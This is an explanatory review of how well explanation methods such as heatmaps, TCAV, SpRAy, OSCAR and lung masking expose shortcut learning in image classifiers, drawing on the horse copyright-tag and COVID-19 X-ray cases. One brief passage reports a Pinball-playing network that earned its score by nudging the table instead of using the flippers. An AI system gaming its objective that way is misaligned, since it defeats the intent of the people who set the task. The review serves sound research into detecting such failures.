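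TCAV is more clearly limited when the shortcut is unknown, because it tests only the concepts it is given. Scores for the anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and normal classifiers, so a developer who tested only the finger joints and the wrist would have learned nothing about the tag.

Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments and testing each one. In Adebayo and colleagues' trial, the software gave the tag its own segment in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Delzer and Bender had similar trouble with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups many heatmaps so that unexpected patterns stand out. It worked poorly for complex features and when the shortcut and label coincided in nearly all images. Failing to find a shortcut also makes the classifier harder to repair, because many correction methods require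 knowing which images contain the shortcut.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and did not tell the rest. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, but only 51 described themselves as researchers or practitioners in the field. These were the median ratings:

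| Help | Normal classifier, uninformed | Faulty classifier, uninformed | Normal classifier, informed | Faulty classifier, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Uninformed participants gave the faulty classifier a 3 when they saw any of the explanations and a 4 when they saw none. The paper marks these differences as statistically significant. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so the explanations created doubt but did not lead people to reject the classifier. Among informed participants, only those who used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

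Doubt is useful only if participants doubt the faulty classifier more than the normal one. With influence functions, uninformed participants also gave the normal classifier a 3, so the explanations seem to have made them more suspicious in general. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they rated the normal classifier one point higher than the faulty one. The paper's statement that no method was effective without prior knowledge therefore seems too strong, at least if a developer would investigate a classifier rated 3.

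TCAV's success with informed participants also looks less distinctive when the normal classifier's ratings are considered. Being informed lowered the ratings of both classifiers by one point, which moved the faulty classifier from the middle of the scale to below it but left the gap between the two at one point. Informed SmoothGrad users showed the same one-point gap, with ratings of 4 and 3.

The table is a poor basis for ranking the methods because its scores are medians of whole-number ratings, which a few people can shift by a full point. Informed participants without explanations rated the faulty classifier higher than the normal one, possibly by chance or because its predictions looked better.

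*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, also summarizes this study less negatively than its own authors do. It says heatmaps helped people detect shortcuts under some conditions and concepts helped more. Across all the studies, the review found that heatmaps often made no difference or did harm, although benefits were more common when people were judging the AI than when they were judging the images.

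### Later tests of people who had no warning

Many studies tell participants about shortcuts, which makes the task easier. The instructions in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), for example, describe the wolf-and-snow shortcut before asking participants to mark irrelevant concepts. Such a study tests how well people can pick out suspicious concepts from a list, but provides little evidence about whether they would have become suspicious unprompted.

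A large trial with clinicians came closer to the situation where nobody knows what to look for. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe how University of Michigan researchers asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some of them from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density when the model was biased.

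Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians had been asked to diagnose patients, not to audit the model, so they may have noticed the strange heatmaps without knowing what to do about them. But hospitals would normally use such a system in the same way, and the heatmaps did not stop the biased predictions from making diagnoses less accurate.

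In *Do explanations expose bias?* (Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, 2025), 40 people compared heatmaps from face-recognition models. The fair model had learned from a balanced set of artificial faces. Of the two biased models, one had seen light-skinned faces only from the front, and the other had seen dark-skinned faces only from the front. Participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when the other model had the bias for dark-skinned faces. When the other model had the bias for light-skinned faces, they preferred the biased model in 58.1% of comparisons.

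The reported p-value for that preference (0.005) is probably too low, because the test treats all choices as independent although each person made many. The task was also unusually hard for a heatmap, because the fault came from poses missing from the training data, so there was no tag or patch to highlight.

### Signs of a shortcut that people cannot see

People may fail to notice a shortcut because the explanation contains no sign of it, or because the sign is too subtle. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations often contain such signs. They began by questioning the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used.

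They invented an ideal heatmap method that highlighted only a planted stripe for faulty classifiers and only the object for normal ones. They also invented a useless method that returned random noise. On images without the stripe, the cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 for the ideal method and 0.996 for the useless one. By contrast, Adebayo and colleagues had found similarities below 0.00023 between random images.

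The contradiction probably comes from how bright the maps were. For two unrelated patches of noise with an average of zero, SSIM reduces to

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{C}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of the two patches and $C$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, usually 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the similarity is 0.005. If both are 0.001, it is 0.998, although the patches are just as unrelated. A rule of thumb such as "0.2 to 0.4 is weak" therefore cannot carry over from one set of maps to another.

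Cardozo and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which is to train a second classifier, here called the detector, to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a normal classifier. The two kinds are equally common, so the detector starts with one bit of uncertainty. The lowest average loss it can reach, in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{faulty}}, P_{\text{normal}})$$

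The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if faulty classifiers produce each explanation as often as normal ones do, and 1 if the two never produce the same explanation. Suppose there are only two possible explanations, A and B. If faulty classifiers produce A 90% of the time and normal ones produce it 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.53 and the detector can be right 90% of the time. Real detectors' losses were too far from the ideal to estimate the divergence reliably, so Cardozo and colleagues report the detector's accuracy instead and call it the explainer divergence score. A score of 50% means that the detector did no better than chance.

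For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal classifiers on simple computer-generated shapes. The detector learned from the explanations of 70 classifiers of each kind, and they tested it on the other 30. With integrated gradients as the heatmap method, these were its scores on images that did not contain the shortcut:

| Planted shortcut | Flat shapes, class with the shortcut | Flat shapes, other classes | 3D shapes, class with the shortcut | 3D shapes, other classes |
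|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 83.7% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 90.1% | 68.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 85.7% | 61.0% | 100% | 98.4% |

The detector could therefore recognise a faulty classifier from heatmaps of images without the shortcut. On the 3D shapes it was almost always right, even for classes that never had the shortcut in training, and Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person. The cause-for-concern measure for the same heatmaps was between 0.81 and 0.85, which would count as high similarity. Since the detector could still use these heatmaps, a high value does not prove that the explanations lack information.

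Rankings of training images also contained information about the shortcut. Over all images, they scored 80% to 89% on the flat shapes, better than the heatmaps, and 68% to 87% on the 3D shapes, worse than the heatmaps. A method that extracted concepts usually did worst.

These results are good evidence against the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown shortcut, but they do not give a developer a way to find one. The detector learned from 140 classifiers that the researchers already knew to be faulty or not, and the faulty ones all had the same shortcut as those in the test. A developer with one suspect classifier has no such collection. To build one, the developer would first have to think of the shortcut, and could then measure the spurious score directly. A more relevant test would be to train the detector on classifiers whose shortcut is a square and try it on classifiers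 whose shortcut is a stripe.

It is also unclear what signal the detector used. A shortcut makes a task easier, which might change the overall strength or texture of a network's gradients in every image. That change would be informative about this group of classifiers, but a different training procedure could produce it without any shortcut.

### A patch that exists only in the training images

An ordinary heatmap marks regions of the image being classified, so it cannot highlight a shortcut that is missing from that image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* demonstrates this with a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. The researchers put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images that contained sheep, but left the test images unchanged. The network learned to rely on the square and often labelled sheep without it as cows. For one of these errors,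 Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, so a developer could reasonably have concluded that the network had used the right part of the image and that the sheep was hard to recognise.

Their own method makes a heatmap of a training image instead. It first looks for training images that affect the network's weights in a similar way to the test image:

$$S = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{test}},\; \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}\bigr)$$

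The two gradients show how each image would change the weights during training. If they are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, so a training step on one image would also help with the other. A negative value means the training image works against the correct label. The heatmap shows how $S$ would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly. For the mislabelled sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the heatmap was brightest on the square.

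The researchers preferred this cosine to influence functions, which often returned unusual images or outliers in their trials. To check that the highlighted training pixels matter, they kept the most highlighted 10% of a CIFAR-10 training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average colour, and trained the network for one more step. The loss on the matching test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%.

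In the sheep experiment, the test images lacked the square, so low accuracy had already revealed a problem. The training heatmap helped explain it. If the test images had also contained the square, accuracy would have looked fine, but an ordinary heatmap could have highlighted the square. Attribution to training pixels is therefore most useful after a classifier has failed on new images and nobody can see why from those images. It also requires the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished classifier may not have.

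There is still little evidence that the method finds shortcuts reliably. In the researchers' other experiment, they added a patch to a growing share of the dog pictures, and the training heatmaps concentrated increasingly on the patch. Some of that increase would occur anyway, because more training pictures contained a patch to highlight. They also did not run the false-alarm test that several ordinary heatmap methods failed, in which the patch is equally common in every class.

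## Shortcuts found in real photographs and scans

Researchers added the tags to the hand X-rays deliberately, but other shortcuts have entered real image collections by accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised many horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Explanations first revealed this shortcut. With classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, researchers first noticed a problem when they tested them on images from other hospitals, and explanations then helped to find the cause.

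### A copyright tag on horse photographs

The horse photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 images in 20 classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network first trained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edge patterns in eight areas of an image and feeds the summaries to a linear model.

The network and the Fisher vector classifier were almost equally good at recognizing horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.60% and 80.45%, respectively. But the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the lower left corner. When the researchers looked there, they found a copyright tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures, which nobody had noticed in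 the almost a decade that the benchmark had been in use.

They then edited the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also pasted a sports car onto a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in this image, but reported one when they added the tag.

These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps, because they changed only the tag and the classifier's answer changed too. But only a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. In many of the others, the classifier relied on the hurdles at riding competitions. It also recognised boats by the water in the lower half of the picture, and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

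### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The method starts with the classifier's score for a class and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. At each unit $j$, it divides the relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that fed into $j$, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

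Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, typically the output of unit $i$ multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a unit with a relevance of 0.9 received contributions of 2 and 1, the method passes back 0.6 and 0.3. Because each step preserves the total, the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

Negative contributions can make this rule unstable. If a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 3 and −2.9, their sum is only 0.1, so the rule passes back 30 and −29. For the neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version that treats positive and negative contributions separately. It passes back twice the unit's relevance through the positive contributions and minus that relevance through the negative ones, so the example gives 2 and −1, however close to zero the sum is.

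LRP can still raise false alarms, as it did with the watermarked cats and dogs, so a highlighted tag is a reason to remove the tag and rerun the classifier.

### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole dataset

To examine a whole dataset, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps. (Kierdorf and Roscher later clustered cauliflower heatmaps to flag errors.) SpRAy has four main steps:

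1. Make an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link similar heatmaps into a network and split it into clusters, a technique called spectral clustering.
4. Estimate how many distinct clusters there are, and show them to a person.

The estimate of how many clusters there are comes from the eigenvalues, numbers that describe how the heatmaps are linked. Each well-separated cluster adds an eigenvalue close to zero. If the eigenvalues begin 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.40, the jump after the fourth suggests four clusters.

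SpRAy found four clusters among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse images. In one cluster, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other riding equipment. The heatmaps in the other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound one of the two classifiers. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded other photographs by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane photographs, this usually produced a smooth strip of blue sky, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers had earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this shortcut.

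SpRAy needs no list of suspected features, but a person has to recognise that a cluster is a problem. It also groups heatmaps by where they are bright, not by what the bright areas show, as the two tag clusters illustrate. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* points out that a watermark in varying positions could be scattered across several clusters. Another limit is the trouble Delzer and Bender had with complex features.

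Networks trained without labels can also solve a task in unintended ways. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that had learned the video game Pinball from only the screen and the score. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, because it had learned to keep the ball scoring by nudging the table. The network was exploiting a loophole in the game rather than a misleading correlation in a dataset, but its high score hid this much as high accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on such a correlation.

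### COVID-19 classifiers at another hospital

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what they had learned. Their first dataset, modelled on those in common use, combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH Clinical Center with the positive cases from a repository of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites. A network could do very well on such a dataset by recognising where an X-ray came from.

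The second collection's 96,270 negative X-rays came from one hospital, while its 1,596 positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period. The collection had looked safer because all of it came from the Valencia region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues report that the two groups of networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new X-rays from the collection they had learned from, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the other collection. The networks therefore lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

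A drop like this does not prove that a network relied on a shortcut, because the task itself may have changed. X-rays in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of disease than X-rays of ordinary patients who tested positive. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, both in this test and with simpler networks.

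### From a failed test to a cause

To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many starting images instead of using a single black one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, arrows, and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the sources of positive and negative X-rays.

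The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but often changed the side markers and borders too. The classifiers reliably changed their answers for the altered images. That result alone doesn't show whether the classifiers relied on real signs or shortcuts, because the networks changed both.

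Swapping only the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray was a cleaner test. The classifier's output was in log odds, which convert directly into probabilities:

| Change to the X-ray | Log odds of COVID-19 | Probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray, marker from the positive one | −13.86 to −0.01 | about one in a million to 50% |
| Positive X-ray, marker from the negative one | 10.00 to 4.37 | 99.995% to 98.8% |
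| Negative X-ray, shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 to −4.77 | 0.001% to 0.8% |

For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that in each of the three tests, at most four of the 1,000 random swaps had as large an effect as the real change. The markers and shoulders therefore influenced the classifier. But each row of the table describes a single example, and only the first change brought the classifier close to a different answer. The experiment does not show how much of the networks' overall performance came from the markers.

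*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions (2021)* describes a similar failure in three published models. Their AUCs were above 0.93 for every class on their usual test images, but their results were clearly worse on outside images. Clinicians who reviewed 500 Grad-CAM maps saw a tendency to focus on bones and soft tissue instead of the lungs. In one example, the model had correctly diagnosed COVID-19 with a probability of 93.8%, so neither the diagnosis nor the confidence indicated a problem.

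### What the explanations added

The second collection had already shown that the COVID-19 networks were unreliable before anyone looked at a heatmap. The explanations suggested why, and the swaps confirmed part of the answer, which made it easier to see what to repair. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital contribute both positive and negative cases, so that recognising the hospital no longer helps the network. Janizek adds that better data made a sizeable difference, while changing the network's design made little.

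Two other studies fit this advice, though neither tests it directly. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task (2022)* reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the model's own hospital system and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside collections. Someone who compared only internal scores would have preferred the networks with 0.99. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checks the data themselves, using networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast, to try to separate positive from negative X-rays. The networks could do this on COVIDx, a popular open collection, but not on three collections assembled by medical professionals. This method can find only the properties that researchers choose to test.

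DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing on outside data is not enough, because the same shortcut may exist at the new hospital. Their figures show that in the Spanish collection, the X-ray beam entered from the front in 58.1% of the positive X-rays but only 4.7% of the negative ones. A classifier that recognised only the beam's direction would have an AUC of 0.77 there. It would score 0.77 again at another hospital with the same pattern, and so appear to work. In the first collection, the beam entered from the front in 26% of the positive source's X-rays and 40% of the negative source's, so the same classifier would score 0.43, worse than guessing.

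The networks could recognise the beam's direction at new hospitals, so a classifier that relied on it could pass an outside test. Explanations might expose such a classifier. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that medical AI systems should not go into use without such explanations. The COVID-19 networks are weak support for that conclusion, since the outside test did expose their problem. A heatmap might also fail to show reliance on the beam's direction, because the direction affects the whole image.

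### Newer ways to search a dataset

Later methods summarise heatmaps by named parts of the image, so that position matters less. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* uses software to outline parts such as "mane" or "hooves" in every picture, and then averages the heatmap inside each outline:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{\text{total importance of the pixels in part } i}{\text{number of pixels in part } i}$$

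Averaging these values over many pictures gives one row per part. In the experiment with watermarked zebras, the watermark's row reached 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. The watermark already stood out when 15% of the training zebras had one.

The same study examined photographs of people in action, in which each activity usually had the same setting, such as a rock wall for climbing. The person was the most influential part in only one of the researchers' six tables, which covered three activities and two networks. However, someone has to tell the software which parts to outline. The researchers listed "watermark" in the watermark test because they had planted it, but a copyright tag that nobody suspected would not have had its own row in the table.

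OSCAR, the method of Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, can find shortcuts that people cannot see. It compares three networks. The first is the one under examination, for example a detector of fluid around the lungs. The second learns the same task from data in which the disease is equally common in men and women, and the third learns to recognise the patient's sex. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their importance to each network, and calculates how similar the first and third rankings are after allowing for the second:

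$$\rho_{13\cdot 2} = \frac{\rho_{13} - \rho_{12}\,\rho_{23}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{12}^2)(1-\rho_{23}^2)}}$$

Here $\rho_{13}$ is the ordinary correlation between the rankings of the first and third networks, and $\rho_{12}$ and $\rho_{23}$ are defined the same way. If $\rho_{13}$ is 0.8, $\rho_{12}$ is 0.5 and $\rho_{23}$ is 0.4, the result is 0.76. A high value means that the disease detector and the sex detector rely on the same parts of the image more than the disease itself would explain.

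Achara and colleagues made sex a strong shortcut by choosing training sets in which 99.5% of the chest X-rays showed either a woman with fluid or a man without it. The result was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and it fell as they added X-rays that broke this pattern. Checking whether a network's internal features reveal the patient's sex would not have detected the shortcut, because the balanced network's features revealed the patient's sex almost as well.

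OSCAR can be used without recognising the shortcut in a picture, but someone must suspect that sex is the shortcut, label every image by sex and train a balanced network for comparison. With those labels, a developer can measure accuracy for each group directly, which had already exposed the problem, but OSCAR also shows where in the image the shortcut lies. Achara and colleagues used these locations to reduce the influence of suspicious regions in a network that judged hair colour in photographs of faces, where sex was again the shortcut. Accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, compared with an average of 21.1% when they moved the correction to the wrong places. On the chest X-rays, the correction helped one network by about four points and slightly harmed the other, perhaps because signs of a patient's sex are spread over the whole image.

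Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, search among the concepts inside a network. Their procedure first looks for unusual heatmaps or unusual patterns in the internal features, and an expert decides whether any of them represents an artefact, such as a sticking plaster beside a mole. From a few examples, it then estimates a direction $h$ in the network's features that stands for the plaster, much as TCAV does. Every other image gets a score:

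$$s = h^\top a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of the image's features. With a direction of (0.6, 0.8), features of (2, 1) score 2.0 and features of (0.5, 0.5) score 0.7, so the expert would check the first image sooner. Each round of checking provides more examples and a better direction.

Pahde and colleagues applied this to skin, digestive-tract and chest images and to heart recordings, and report finding and reducing both planted and naturally occurring shortcuts. They say the framework requires no prior knowledge of the shortcut, which is true of the search, but the expert still has to recognise the artefact. They also acknowledge that an automatic search for concepts may not find a direction that matches the artefact.

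### Hiding the lungs

A simpler test, which needs no explanation method, is to hide the lungs and check whether a classifier can still diagnose lung disease. If it can, something else in the image must predict the diagnosis. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, the source of the negative Spanish X-rays in the COVID-19 study. They trained networks on whole X-rays, on X-rays without the lungs and on the lungs alone. For the last two, they cut either along the outline of the lungs or along a rectangle around them, because the outline itself could reveal a disease.

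Networks trained on images with the whole rectangle missing could still detect fluid around the lungs with an AUC of at least 0.85, and pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74. Part of this could come from general facts about the patient, which a network may infer from the rest of the body. But a simple model given the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached an AUC of only 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia.

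This shows that the information is present, but not that an ordinary network uses it. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on whole X-rays on the altered images. For all five findings they studied, these networks did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. For three findings, they performed close to or below the level of guessing when shown only the precisely outlined lungs.

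A partly blank X-ray, like a sufficient pixel subset, is unlike any of the network's training images. Some of the area outside the lungs is also relevant. An enlarged heart, one of the five findings, lies mostly outside the lung outlines, and fluid can collect at their edge. The rectangle partly addresses this problem, but the results for the outlines are harder to interpret.

The masking test gave a more reassuring result on photographs of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle hid it, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Networks given only the disc reached 0.78, higher than the 0.68 for whole photographs. The masking test therefore does not flag every classifier as relying on shortcuts.

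Masking and the explanation methods make different demands on people:

| Method | What people must supply first | What people must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering heatmaps (SpRAy) | Nothing beyond the images | A suspicious cluster |
| Averaging heatmaps over named parts | A list of parts | A suspicious part on the list |
| OSCAR | A suspected attribute, labelled in every image | Nothing |
| Concept search | Nothing for the search itself | An artefact among the unusual concepts |
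| Testing on outside data | Labelled images from elsewhere | Nothing |
| Hiding the relevant region | An outline of that region | Nothing |

Masking can reveal that a classifier uses a shortcut nobody has thought of, provided that the shortcut lies outside the hidden region. It would have shown that the horse classifier could recognise some pictures of horses from one corner, but it would not have identified the tag there as the cause. A heatmap is more useful after masking has revealed a problem, because the developer then knows there is something to look for.

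### How many shortcuts go unfound?

The horse and COVID-19 cases show that explanations can lead people to real shortcuts. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because researchers publish the shortcuts they find. Suppose that 100 classifiers have a hidden shortcut and heatmaps expose it in ten. The literature would then contain ten convincing discoveries, the same number as if only ten classifiers had a shortcut and heatmaps exposed it in all of them.

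The cases studied were also ones where explanation methods were likely to succeed. DeGrave and colleagues chose COVID-19 collections because the way the images had been assembled made shortcuts almost inevitable. The copyright tag was a compact piece of legible text in nearly the same place each time, which is about the easiest kind of shortcut to see in a heatmap. Researchers who plant shortcuts know how many there are to find, but they too have mostly used marks that stand out.

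The blue margins around the aeroplanes are a rare documented case of an explanation method missing a shortcut, and the researchers found them only because they tried a second method. A better estimate of how often this happens would start with classifiers that outside data or masking had already shown to use a naturally occurring shortcut. Reviewers unaware of those results would examine heatmaps from these classifiers and from others that had passed the same tests, then say which classifiers they would reject. The PadChest and glaucoma networks would be reasonable ones to test first.
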